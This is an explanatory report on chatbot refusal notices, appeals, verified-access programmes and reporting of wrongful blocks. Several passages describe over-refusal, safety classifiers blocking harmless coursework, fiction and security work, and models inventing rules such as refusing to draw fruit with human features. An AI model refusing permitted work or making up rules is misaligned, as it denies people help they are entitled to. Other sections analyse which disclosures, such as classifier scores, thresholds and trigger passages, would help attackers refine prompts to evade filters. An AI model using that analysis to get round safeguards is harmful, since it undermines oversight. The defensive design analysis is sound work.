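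Nahar and colleagues found no sign that people trust a chatbot's answers more when it sometimes refuses, as they might if refusing made it seem more careful. Participants judged the answers to be about as accurate whether or not the system also refused, and whether or not it gave reasons.

In this case the participants were right, because every group saw equal numbers of true and false answers, and anyone who took the refusals as a sign of care would have been misled. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would adjust their trust if they could learn something real about the system from the stated cause, such as which model had written the answer.

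Professional testers have made good use of exactly that information. Agents' Last Exam is a set of long tasks with checkable results. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the test's evaluators separated the tasks that Fable 5 did alone from those that its safeguards passed to Opus 4.8:

| Tasks | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Those Fable 5 did alone | 22.8% passed | 23.8% passed |
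| Those diverted to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% passed | – |
| All tasks | 22.0% passed | 24.0% passed |

GPT-5.5 did about as well on the full set as on the tasks that Fable 5 did alone, so the diverted tasks were probably not much harder. The lower pass rate on them is more likely due to the switch. Because the scores are reported separately, a company whose work rarely sets off the safeguards can expect results near the top row, while a biology laboratory can expect results nearer the second.

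The testers benefited without knowing why a task had set off a classifier. They needed only the name of the model that did the work, which Claude Code recorded in a separate log entry. But they had to search the logs for it, which an ordinary user probably wouldn't do.

The evidence on fairness is more encouraging. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, giving a reason raised the rating for ethical appropriateness from 3.60 to 4.51. However, the style of the reply explained about 22% of the variation in these ratings, while the purpose of the request, harmless or malicious, explained only 0.04%. People judged how the chatbot treated them and gave little weight to whether they deserved a refusal. A polite reason could therefore make a false positive feel fair, and the user might then not challenge it.

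In *Did You Suspect the Post Would Be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed their posts. Of these users, 37% did not understand why. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again. The explanations may not have caused this difference, since the study was not an experiment and moderators may have explained the removals that were easiest to justify.

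### Does an explanation change what people do?

Reddit also provides some of the best evidence on later behaviour. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) examined 32 million posts and found that users who received explanations had lower odds of further removals. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is relevant to chatbots because nearly all their notices are automatic.

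The finding applies best to a policy refusal under a rule the user didn't know. Each Reddit community has its own rules, such as a required format for titles, and a newcomer can break one by accident. A newcomer who gets an explanation learns the rule and follows it next time. The airline passenger who asks a chatbot about the weather is in a similar position. But someone blocked by a false positive has already followed the rule, and can learn only how the filter goes wrong.

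Fewer blocks would also be an ambiguous result for a chatbot. Users might have learned the rule, or they might have given up on a subject they were entitled to ask about. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 1,123 Reddit posts about moderation in six AI tools, along with more than 33,000 comments, and analysed a random selection. According to a University of Chicago summary of the study, one user described being "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings" and not using the tool. This user's absence would reduce the number of blocks, just as learning the rule would.

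The posts came from people using AI for creative work. Fiction writers complained that filters blocked violence in historical and fantasy stories. Others got different results from identical requests, sometimes apparently depending on the account. The explanations were often generic and gave little idea of what had gone wrong or how to fix it. Gao and colleagues found the posts by searching for words such as "censor" and "ban", so they learned a lot about what frustrates people but couldn't tell how common these experiences are.

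Even a correct explanation may not help the user much if it only cites "our content policy". Gao and colleagues looked up the policies of 14 AI tools in late 2024 and found the relevant passages scattered over 44 web pages. Only one tool, the image generator CivitAI, had a separate policy or section that set out all its rules on forbidden content. A novelist who learns that a battle scene broke the policy still has to find the rule and work out whether it covers fiction. Naming the rule and linking to it would save most of that effort.

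The claim that people send better error reports when they know the cause is the least tested of the four. Pasch, Zheng and colleagues, and Nahar and colleagues all measured preferences or ratings instead. Famulare investigated the cause himself, and his bug report gave Anthropic something specific to check, but most users would need the notice to tell them the cause.

### What developers have promised

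Anthropic and OpenAI have both published norms on how open their models should be when they refuse. Claude's constitution (Askell et al.) says that Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look for help elsewhere, but that it does not always have to explain why.

This would rule out the vague answers that Zheng and colleagues' participants liked best among the alternatives to a full answer. It also protects the user's option to go elsewhere. But a user who wants to stay and fix the problem needs to know more, such as whether to reword the request or apply for verified access, and Claude may leave that out.

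In the first version of its *Model Spec* (2024), a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI said that an ideal refusal would cite the exact rule without making assumptions about the user's intentions. In practice, it had found that citing a rule could sound preachy or accusatory. Models also invented rules, and users had reported one that claimed it wasn't allowed to draw fruit with human features. So OpenAI trained its models to say "can't" and give few details. It admitted that it wasn't happy with this, because "can't" could mean either that the model is unable to do something or that a policy forbids it.

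Both documents are about the model's own behaviour, so they don't settle what a notice should tell the user when a separate classifier blocks an answer.

### When a reason does harm

OpenAI's worry about preachiness has some support. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, analysed the language of chatbot refusals and found that they tend to raise the moral stakes, although they open with apologies. Someone who asked an innocent question may well resent that more than a plain "no". Zappavigna didn't study people's reactions to the refusals, but the low win rate of ethical refusals in Chatbot Arena is consistent with resentment.

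An AI can state the cause of a refusal without making a moral judgment. For example, "A filter for cybersecurity stopped this request, and it sometimes stops harmless ones" describes the system without accusing the user. It is also more useful to an innocent user than a paragraph on the dangers of hacking. Researchers would still have to test whether people resent this message less.

People may also stop reading refusal notices. That could be why giving reasons made so little difference to those who saw four refusals in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, although the researchers didn't check whether participants had read the reasons. A notice that changes with the cause is probably harder to ignore than one that always looks the same, and it gives people some reason to keep reading.

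The most serious risk is that people will believe a false reason. Nahar and colleagues assigned the two reasons to questions as part of the study design, and no system had actually searched for information and failed to find it. The reasons still raised satisfaction when refusals were rare, and neither worked better than the other. A provider that gave false explanations could see the same improvement in its ratings, with no sign of a problem.

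A false reason can leave users worse off than no reason. In an invented example, 60 of every 100 people refused need to remove an attachment, and the other 40 need to apply for verified access. If they get no reason and all try the more common remedy first, 40 start with the wrong one. If they all follow a notice that gives the right cause 90% of the time, 10 start with the wrong one, but if the notice is right only half the time, 50 do. The notice here has to be right more than 60% of the time to help users choose, and more often still if one wrong step is much worse than the other.

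The software usually records which filter acted and which model answered, so a notice based on those records should easily be accurate enough. A model's own account of why it refused is much less reliable and might not be. Yet the model's account is often longer, friendlier and closer to the user's question, and Pasch found that people prefer ethical refusals that are longer and more relevant.

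## How much can a notice reveal without helping attackers?

Even an accurate notice has a drawback, because anything a provider tells users about why it blocked a request also informs people trying to get past the block. In *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), an interview study of people who work on moderation, one participant says that social media companies avoid transparency because they fear "the bad actors who game their systems". Another points out that this secrecy also hurts the companies, since outside experts can't suggest improvements to practices they can't see.

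Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, examine this defence of secrecy for automated decisions such as hiring and lending. By "gaming" they mean behaviour that wins someone a favourable decision they don't deserve. They argue that disclosing a fact seriously increases the risk of gaming only if four conditions hold:

- The system relies on an imperfect stand-in for what really matters.
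- The fact concerns something people can change.
- Changing it is worth the cost to them.
- The change improves their result without making them more deserving.

Chatbots usually meet the first three conditions. Their classifiers make mistakes, users can change their wording, and trying again takes little effort. The risk of a notice therefore depends on whether its information would help a harmful request get through while leaving it just as harmful. A student who removes an attachment to get a harmless question answered is correcting an error, not gaming the classifier. Cofone and Strandburg count this kind of correction as a benefit of disclosure.

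### What each detail is worth

A notice could include any of these details:

| Detail | Use to an honest user | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| That a safeguard acted | Rules out an outage | Almost none, since the request has visibly failed |
| Which layer acted | Helps them choose between rewording, removing a file and asking the application developer | Little, since the form of the refusal often shows it |
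| Policy category | Points to the relevant rule and to any verified access programme | Little, since they know what they asked for |
| The classifier's confidence | A weak hint that the block was borderline | High, since it shows whether a failed attempt came closer |
| The passage that triggered it | High, since it shows what to remove | High, since it shows what to disguise |
| The threshold for blocking | Almost none | High, especially together with the confidence |

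The first three details add little risk when the user can already see that the request failed. Anthropic's argument for hiding its restriction on AI development work was that attackers would not know when they had failed, but that doesn't apply when a provider blocks a request openly. An attacker learns slightly more from the category if the request covered several subjects, but an honest user with a long, mixed document needs the same information.

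Confidence scores are much riskier than a plain block, because they show attackers whether each change to a prompt brings them closer to getting through. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers in both countries refined their attacks and aimed their research better when they had direct access to its classifiers' scores. Anthropic concluded that such data speeds up the discovery of weaknesses. The testers also had unprotected versions of the models and documents about the safeguards, so it's hard to say how much the scores contributed on their own, although Anthropic singled them out.

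Azure and Google Cloud show severity or probability ratings to developers. This is reasonable because developers can adjust those filters and need to see what each setting does. The filters also cover subjects such as insults and sexual content, where one harmful answer usually does limited damage. One harmful answer about biological weapons could do far more, so a provider has good reason to disclose less about a filter for that subject.

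The hardest choice is whether to show the passage that triggered a block, because it would help both honest users and attackers. An honest user may never have seen the passage, since it can come from a stored memory or a search result. A provider could compromise by naming only where the passage was found, such as "your message", "an attached file" or "a connected data source". Famulare, the user blocked at "hello!", would then have known to check his list of data sources. An attacker would learn which part to work on, but not which words triggered the block.

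Sometimes the provider won't know which part of the request triggered the classifier. To find out, it may have to rerun the request without each part in turn, which takes time and computing power, and the classifier may have reacted to a combination of parts. If the provider doesn't know, the notice shouldn't name a part, because a wrong guess would lead the user to delete the wrong file.

A student can't do anything with the threshold number, but it helps to know that the provider set the threshold cautiously. A provider can reveal that without giving the number, as Anthropic did when it explained its safety margin in words and diagrams.

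### Should safeguards depend on secrecy?

Security engineers have argued about a similar question since the 19th century, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder extended the idea to computer systems, writing that "the design should not be secret" (quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog, 2005). They argued that an open design lets reviewers look for flaws without weakening the system and lets sceptical users check it for themselves, and that nobody can keep a widely distributed design secret anyway.

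The principle is hard to apply to a safety classifier, which has no secret key that can be easily replaced. A bank can publish how its login system works because each customer still has a secret password, and the bank can replace a leaked password in a minute. A classifier's decisions depend on its weights, and replacing those means retraining it. Anthropic took several weeks to rewrite the rules for its biology classifier before it could retrain the classifier. Publishing the weights would therefore be more like publishing every customer's password than publishing how the login system works.

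There is also a good case for secrecy. In CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity*, a researcher who helped popularise the slogan "no security through obscurity" complains that people misuse it. He argues that secrecy makes attackers do more work and may force them to probe the system, which gives its owner a chance to notice. But he warns against making secrecy the main protection, because it fails completely once the secret is out. For a chatbot, this suggests keeping the scores private while assuming that determined attackers will eventually work out some of the same information. The provider therefore needs other defences, such as training the model itself to refuse and monitoring for misuse afterwards.

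None of this justifies keeping the rules secret. Anthropic publishes lists of permitted and forbidden cybersecurity work, which even cover subjects its cybersecurity classifiers are supposed to ignore, such as cheating in games and solving captchas. Reading that ransomware is forbidden doesn't help anyone build it, but an analyst who gets blocked while reviewing server logs can find "log analysis" among the permitted uses and conclude that the block was probably a mistake.

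OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) goes a little further by committing the company to being open about other significant changes to its models' behaviour, such as those made to comply with local laws. Without this openness, a user might mistake a legal restriction for a fault because a friend abroad got an answer to the same question.

Tax authorities have set a similar limit on disclosure. *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications* (2017) reports that officials building models to detect tax fraud worried mainly that the models would become less useful if their weights were public.

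Very specific rules can blur this distinction because they also describe the detector. *I Don't Have Faith in the Developers to Use My Feedback* (2026), a study of how video games handle reports of abuse, gives the example of players who know the rules will always flag a certain word, so they switch to a variant and go on being abusive. Anthropic gave its government testers a more detailed version of its content policy, including specific prohibited requests, and found that this and other internal documents helped the testers decide where to look for weaknesses. Public rules should therefore describe activities, such as "developing malware", and leave out the requests or phrases that a classifier looks for.

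Cofone and Strandburg accept that a secret test is sometimes best, when an accurate test that people can't game would be too difficult or expensive to build. Today's biology classifiers probably fit that description. But a company can also cite security to hide a system that works badly, so they would make it justify its secrecy. They would first require it to publish its error rates, which show outsiders how good the system is without helping anyone game it. For a chatbot, the most useful figures would probably be false positive rates for each subject. Anthropic already measures these for billing, but its help page lists only the subjects with the lowest rates.

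### Sharing more with fewer people, or later

Anthropic's refusal categories are usefully broad. The label "biology" is enough for a student to find the relevant rule. A hundred narrower categories would help the student only slightly more, but would show an attacker which distinctions the classifier makes.

A provider can also delay the details. Someone adjusting a harmful request wants feedback within seconds, and would learn much less from an explanation that arrives a week later, after the provider has retrained the classifier. The explanation may also come too late to help the student with the coursework, but a company deciding whether to keep using the chatbot would still want to know that last week's blocks were mistakes.

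Publishing statistics is another way to inform users without helping attackers. *I Don't Have Faith in the Developers to Use My Feedback* recommends that game companies publish broad, anonymous figures about moderation if they can't reveal the process. A chatbot provider could publish, for each subject, the share of reviewed blocks that turned out to be wrong. An attacker would learn nothing from these figures about any particular request.

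Notices to verified users could include more detail. A provider that has checked who a researcher is and what the work involves can reasonably name the passage that caused a block, and it knows whom to investigate if someone starts using the account to test the filter. But someone could steal the account, or the researcher could be dishonest, so even these notices should probably leave out the classifier's scores.

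The most sensitive details can go to outside testers. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British government body non-public tools and details of their safeguards. This lets someone independent check a classifier that the public can't inspect. But the arrangement is voluntary, and in September 2026 eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that the institute would not get Claude Mythos 5.1 until after its release. Cofone and Strandburg note that intermediaries have their own interests, so it matters who pays an auditor.

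### Charging for blocked requests

A provider can make each attempt more expensive instead of revealing less. Anthropic didn't do this at first. When Fable 5 came out, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) told developers in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that input would be free if a classifier blocked a request before the model wrote anything. Anthropic didn't count these refusals towards rate limits then either, so a blocked attempt cost next to nothing.

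Anthropic now charges for such refusals in biology, AI development and reasoning extraction, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. All refusals, including free ones, count towards the rate limit.

The charge most affects attackers who need to send many requests. Someone trying to copy a model by collecting its reasoning may send an enormous number, and would pay for each one Anthropic blocked. The charge would hardly matter to a government with a weapons programme. That matters in biology because Anthropic partly justifies its safeguards there by citing a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have biological and chemical weapons programmes.

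Users whose harmless requests are blocked by mistake also pay, and the price depends on how much text the model was given to read, not on how suspicious the text looked. A student who attaches a 40,000-token textbook chapter would pay 100 times as much for one mistaken block as an attacker pays for a 400-token attempt. If a less capable model then answers the question, the student pays for that too. Anthropic gives a credit, but it covers the cost of loading the conversation into the second model, not the mistaken refusal.

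An honest user who gives up after one or two attempts loses little. But the charge is still hard to defend if the notice doesn't mention it, because a vague notice encourages people to keep trying. A provider could also refund the charge when a reviewer finds that a block was wrong.

### Four notices for one student

In this invented example, a biology student asks a chatbot how cholera makes people lose so much water, and attaches a set of lecture notes on bacterial toxins. The question is harmless and so are the notes, but a classifier reacts to the notes and blocks the request. The shortest useful notice might read:

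> A safety check blocked this request. This doesn't mean that you broke a rule.

The student now knows that it wasn't an outage and that nobody is accusing them of anything. But they will probably reword the question, which was never the problem, and pay for a second block. A more detailed notice would prevent that:

> Our biology filter blocked this request because of something in your attached file. We set the filter cautiously, so it also blocks some harmless questions, including coursework. You can try again without the file or use a less capable model. We charge for blocked biology requests, including repeated ones. If you think this was a mistake, you can report it with code B-2291.

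The provider doesn't call the block a mistake, because it doesn't yet know that. An attacker who reads this notice learns the subject, which was obvious, and that the file mattered. For its most dangerous subjects, a provider might decide to leave out the part about the file. The full version reveals much more:

> Our biology filter blocked this request because of the second paragraph on page 6 of "Bacterial toxins.pdf". The request scored 0.63, and we block everything above 0.60. You can remove the paragraph and try again. We charge for blocked biology requests, including repeated ones. If you think this was a mistake, you can report it with code B-2291.

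The page number helps the student, who can keep the rest of the notes. The scores don't help the student, but an attacker could use them to see how close the request came to getting through. A provider could reasonably send the page number to a verified university account and withhold the scores.

The fourth notice is for a day when the same question fails because of an outage that the provider has already found:

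> A fault on our side is stopping all requests. Your question and file didn't cause it, and you don't need to change them. We won't charge you for this attempt. You can try again after 15:00 and follow the repair under incident 4127.

This notice can be open about the cause because there is no block to get past, but it should not identify the component that failed. That detail would not change what the student does, and announcing a broken filter could invite misuse because some systems, such as Azure's, let requests through unchecked when a filter breaks. An application could show this notice automatically if the API reports server errors separately from refusals, as Anthropic's normally does.

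## What can a user do about a refusal that seems wrong?

The student with the cholera question now has a report code, but using it may not get the question answered. A user can try four things after a refusal that seems wrong, and they differ in who decides and whether the user hears back.

| Route | Who decides | What the user supplies | Does an answer come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword, or switch model | The same safeguards, or another model's | A changed request | Yes, within seconds |
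| Report | Possibly nobody, for that case | A click, or details for support staff | Usually not after a click; support may reply |
| Appeal | The provider's reviewers | Account details and an explanation | Yes, but mainly about bans and warnings |
| Verified access | The provider's verification team | Proof of identity and a description of the work | Yes, about future requests |

None of these gives an ordinary user a fresh decision on one refused message. Anthropic and OpenAI have appeal forms, but they are for people who have lost an account or received a warning.

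### Rewording and switching models

OpenAI advises people with cybersecurity questions to ask for a defensive result and leave out exploit details they don't need. For biology, it suggests focusing on safety or prevention and cutting unnecessary procedural detail. An administrator who asked how to break into an old router could instead ask how to tell whether someone has already broken in. This works well if the goal was detection, but it doesn't help a tester who needs the exploit.

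Rewording a refused request too many times can put the user's account at risk. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists attempts to get around safety filters among the common reasons for a warning, and further violations can lead to the loss of the account. Repeated honest rewording can look like an attempt to get around the filters, so it makes sense to stop after one or two tries.

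Switching models is more predictable, because Anthropic publishes which models have which safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Opus 5.5 passes dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, which doesn't pass biology requests to another model. A toxicology student can therefore avoid the interruption by starting with Opus 5. Opus 5 has its own biology safeguards, so it may still refuse. The student can then try another company's model, as El Touny did when Copilot would not summarise her documents.

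### Reporting the refusal

The easiest way to report a refusal that seems wrong is to click a feedback button. OpenAI offers a thumbs-down button for individual responses, and its *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* suggests using the one beside the moderation warning when OpenAI's website for trying out models flags a safe answer. Anthropic has a "Send feedback" option and particularly wants reports of blocks that seem unrelated to any of its classifiers' subjects, and of legitimate security work that keeps falling back. Both companies use this feedback to improve their systems, but neither promises to reply or to review the request again.

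If OpenAI repeatedly blocks a clearly harmless request, the user can contact its support staff, who need the exact safety message, the model and product, the date, time and time zone, and the request ID. A developer can find most of this in a log, but someone using ChatGPT on a phone may have closed the conversation before contacting support, so it helps to take a screenshot straight away.

Even a user with the right details may not know where to send them. In the OpenAI forum thread *Just trying to help report errors*, a developer had received an error message from an image model with a request ID and the address of OpenAI's help site. The developer found no form there, and another user explained how to report the error through the support chat in the corner of the page. The student's report code would be just as frustrating if the notice didn't link to a form that accepted it.

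It's hard to say how often reports of wrong refusals get a reply. The nearest test concerns the opposite complaint, that ChatGPT had been too permissive. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), describes how the group set up an account for an imaginary 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful answers through OpenAI's form for EU users. Only one report got a response. Twenty reports through a different form are thin evidence about refusals, but a company that rarely responds to reports of harmful answers to a child seems unlikely to respond to many about refused coursework help.

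A user who gets no reply to a report can't tell whether it was reviewed or lost. For users in the UK, OpenAI aims to finish reviewing reports, appeals and complaints within 10 business days, but it follows up only if it needs more information or has some to share.

Customers in Anthropic's verified access programme for security work have the closest thing to an appeal against a single refusal. In September 2026, a company in the programme posted its approval email, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), which links to a form for suspected false positives. The customer first has to check that the block happened in the approved organisation and that the rules allow the activity. Anthropic promises that its team "will review the specific block", but doesn't promise to report the outcome.

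OpenAI invites customers of its security programme, Daybreak, to contact support when it blocks clearly defensive work. It asks them to describe the task briefly, without secrets, and to say whether they own the systems or have permission to test them. An unverified user might have equally good evidence, but a thumbs-down button is a poor way to submit it.

### Appealing a ban or warning

Users whom Anthropic has banned can appeal to its Safeguards team by logging in with the banned account and filling in a form. Users who receive a warning can object by email. If Anthropic has paused an organisation because of unusual activity, a member whose own account is in good standing can click "Request a review". Anthropic says replies are taking longer than normal.

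OpenAI puts an appeal link in the email that announces a ban, and has a separate form for people who can't find the email. The user supplies the account's ID numbers and any relevant context. Someone whose account was hacked should also say when it happened and give details of any charges they didn't make. Users can appeal warnings the same way.

OpenAI also hears appeals about one kind of content, custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular purposes. If OpenAI stops someone from sharing one, they can appeal and get the outcome by email. OpenAI could conceivably do the same for refused messages, but there are far more of those, and most matter much less to the person affected.

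What Google users can do depends on the product. Developers on Google Cloud can loosen the adjustable filters themselves, which is quicker than any appeal, but they can't change the fixed ones. Gemini app users have a thumbs-down button. The campaign site No AI Lockout also lists a Google Search help page on appealing feature restrictions, but this again covers access to a feature rather than individual refusals.

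An appeal doesn't always tell the user what went wrong. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter describes losing a ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse" after pasting in the CVs of applicants for security-testing jobs. The recruiter suspected that a classifier had reacted to the skills listed in the CVs. OpenAI rejected the appeal, and the recruiter doubted that a person had read it, having seen other users quote the same wording from unrelated cases.

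A developer in Kazakhstan describes a similar case in *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*. The developer answered an AI support agent's questions, and OpenAI denied the appeal in less than 24 hours. OpenAI never named the violation and would not consider further appeals.

Both accounts come only from the users, and OpenAI may have had evidence they left out. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says the company combines automated tools with human review, but that doesn't establish who decided these two appeals. If the recruiter's theory is right, a human reviewer could have recognised a CV immediately. An innocent user who gets a fast, generic rejection doesn't know which fact to correct and has nowhere to send the correction.

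### What Anthropic's appeal figures show

Anthropic (2025) reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024. Anthropic (2026) reported more than ten times as many for the first half of 2026. The last two columns are calculated from the company's rounded figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4% |
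| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 11% |

The *overturn rate* is the share of appeals that end with Anthropic reversing the ban. The 11% in the last row covers only the roughly 4% of bans that were appealed. If Anthropic was wrong only in the cases it overturned, it wrongly banned 42,000 accounts, or 0.4% of all those it banned. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as those that were appealed, the number would be about 1.2 million.

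The true figure may well lie between those figures, since people who know they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal than someone running hundreds of spam accounts. But an innocent person may also give up or open an account with another company.

The reviewers' decisions aren't a perfect measure of error either. A reviewer may reject a good appeal, or restore an account because of something Anthropic couldn't have known when it imposed the ban, such as a hacker's use of a stolen password. Some appeals also come in a later six-month period than the ban.

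The jump from 3% to 11% is hard to explain from outside Anthropic. Between the last two periods, bans and appeals rose nearly eightfold, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. The company may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or banned more people for reasons that are easy to disprove. For example, someone banned for living in an unsupported country might be able to show that they live somewhere else.

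A change in what Anthropic counts is a less likely explanation. For early 2025, Anthropic (2025) described bans only as a response to usage policy violations. Its next report (Anthropic, 2026) added violations of its terms of service and supported-region rules. But the overturn rate for that period was still about 3%, so the wider description can't explain the later jump by itself.

None of these figures cover refused messages, and no provider appears to publish how many refusals users report or how many of those reports are right. According to No AI Lockout, OpenAI has no single public table of bans and appeals comparable to Anthropic's.

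Cost is probably one reason providers don't offer appeals for refused messages. Reviewing Anthropic's 398,000 appeals at five minutes each would take about 32 people working full time for six months, and refused messages could produce many more cases. A provider could still review a random sample, or only refusals that the same user had reported several times.

### When AI reviews an AI's decision

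Large social platforms handle disputes about individual posts. In EU transparency reports for the second half of 2025, the largest platforms and search engines that disclosed outcomes had fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39% of the 45.3 million complaints they decided. Comparing this with Anthropic's 11% doesn't show who makes more mistakes, because complaints about removed posts and appeals against chatbot bans come from different people and concern different rules. But the platforms' figures show that a company can reconsider millions of small decisions, at least if it automates much of the work.

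Many users also complain about automation. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with her husband on Facebook and Instagram, where they had nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged her accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. She appealed, and a week later Meta turned her down and told her she couldn't request another review.

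That same month, Meta had announced that it would let AI judge more accounts and handle appeals. It later laid off thousands of staff, including people who did this work. More than 60,000 users signed a petition asking the company to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

Meta replied that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10% more violations. It added that its older tools were responsible for all five bans The New York Times had asked about. These figures may be a good argument for using AI to make the first decision, but for an appeal it matters more whether the reviewer makes *different* mistakes from the system that imposed the ban.

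If 100 wrongly banned people appeal, a human reviewer who misjudges one case in five would restore about 80 accounts. An AI reviewer might misjudge only one case in ten overall, but if it makes the same mistakes as the AI that imposed the bans, it could uphold nearly all 100 bans.

A reviewer may also need facts that aren't in the posts. Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. An AI that re-examined only the content might have applied its rules correctly and still upheld the ban. Rodney sent identity documents and contacted Meta staff on LinkedIn, but Constantin reports that nothing worked until the Times intervened.

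This suggests that chatbot appeals should go to a person, or at least to a different system that can consider new evidence. Users of social platforms in the EU can sometimes take a dispute to an independent body, as Jahangir explains in an interview on the first such cases.

### Who can get verified access?

OpenAI's Daybreak programme began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledged that restrictions meant to prevent harm have long hindered honest work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, which allow increasingly risky work.

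| Programme | Open to | Main requirements | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on paid plans | Photo ID or business details; a description of the work; security controls | Two days (target) |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Evidence of a testing team's credentials; background checks; stricter security | Two weeks (target), currently longer |
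| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations testing critical systems | Proof of permission to test them; a review involving the US government | No target |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue, for individuals | Adults on eligible paid plans, in some regions | An identity check and a physical security key | Depends on the review |

Approval can be quick for a recognised professional. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved three hours later. The writer thought the block was right because the system could not identify the person asking. The newsletter suggests that approval depends on public work tied to an organisation, such as published research or credit for discovering a software flaw.

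By default, approval under Anthropic's programme covers only work on the applicant's own systems, so a firm that tests other companies' defences needs a separate approval for that service. Approved users may still be blocked wrongly.

The applicant gives up some privacy in return. Anthropic may ask for a live selfie as well as photo ID, and it generally requires participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. That data might include a tester's prompts describing a client's unpatched flaws. The blog post *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares the programme to the identity checks that banks run on customers, and points out that offensive security research can no longer come from an anonymous account. This is a loss for a researcher who has good reason to hide their name, perhaps because a software company has threatened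 to sue.

Refusals in biology are harder to resolve for people working alone. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified organisations access to its most capable models for their own research. Anthropic's separate plan for scientists, described in August 2026, requires a principal investigator (the head of a research group) at an academic or nonprofit institution, who can then add lab members. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* limits access to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and acknowledges that OpenAI's standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers.

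Relying on institutions would save a provider from judging every applicant itself. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal for identity checks in biology, points out that institutions already vet researchers through hiring, training, and biosafety and ethics reviews. But this approach leaves out retired virologists and amateur biologists, however careful they are, and probably the student with the cholera question, who attends a university but doesn't work in a laboratory.

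An institution's approval doesn't prove good intentions either. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. That is a good reason to keep monitoring verified users, which means retaining their data. It also weakens the case for treating a lack of institutional affiliation as a sign of danger.

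The programmes can also make mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* said the company expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and offered them a form for reports and appeals. Anthropic currently advises rejected applicants to reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. In October, it listed some of its reasons for rejection, including two that an applicant can't fix with a better document: the laws an organisation operates under and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers.

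OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule a verification decision or explain the checks behind it, which is hard on anyone rejected because of a fault. In Daybreak, a technical problem in OpenAI's verification process has already led the company to remove access from some individuals. It apologised and asked them to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval.

Verified access is worth the trouble for someone whose daily work falls under a rule against dual-use requests, but it is a poor remedy for a false positive. A programmer who can't get help with ordinary debugging is already within the rules, and would be handing over a passport because the classifier made a mistake. Anthropic is also working on safeguards that use "account trust signals". If those include a long record of harmless use, they could help people who have no institution to vouch for them, although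 a new user would have no record.

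## How can reports of wrong refusals correct a classifier or a policy?

A report of a wrong refusal can help everyone who would run into the same block, if it reaches someone who can fix the cause, while verified access helps only the person who gets it. Providers publish little about how they handle reports, but some steps are hard to avoid. The student who asked about cholera, and whose lecture notes set off the biology filter, is a useful example.

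### From a report to a fix

The student sends the provider the code from the notice. The provider can use it to look up the question, the attached notes, the classifier's score and the settings in use, so the student doesn't have to supply them. The provider also needs to know which version of the classifier was running, and the model's name doesn't identify it. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test from June 2026, warns that a provider can retune a classifier without changing the model. If a reviewer tries the question a month later and it goes through, that may only mean the classifier has changed.

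Good records help in correcting a classifier or a policy. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the US privacy group EPIC, lists actions recommended by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. These include keeping a version history and a database of every change, the reason for it and how staff tested it.

The reviewer then works out the cause, because each cause needs a different person to fix it:

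| What the reviewer finds | Who should get the report | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| The system loaded the wrong settings | Engineers | The software |
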